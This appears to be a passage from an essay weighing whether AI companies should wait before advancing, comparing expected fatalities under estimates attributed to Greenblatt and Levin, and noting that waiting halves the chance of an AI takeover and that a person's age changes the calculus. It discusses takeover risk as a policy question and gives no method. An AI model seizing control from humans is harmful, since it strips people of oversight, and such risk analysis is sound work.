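With Greenblatt's estimate of expected fatalities, this person does slightly better if nobody waits, but with an estimate of about Levin's size, they do better if companies wait. Someone who cares mainly that humans keep control would favour waiting under either estimate, since it halves the chance of a takeover. The first person's result also depends on their age, because the chance of dying during a ten-year wait is far below 10% for a healthy 30-year-old and far above it for an 85-year-old.
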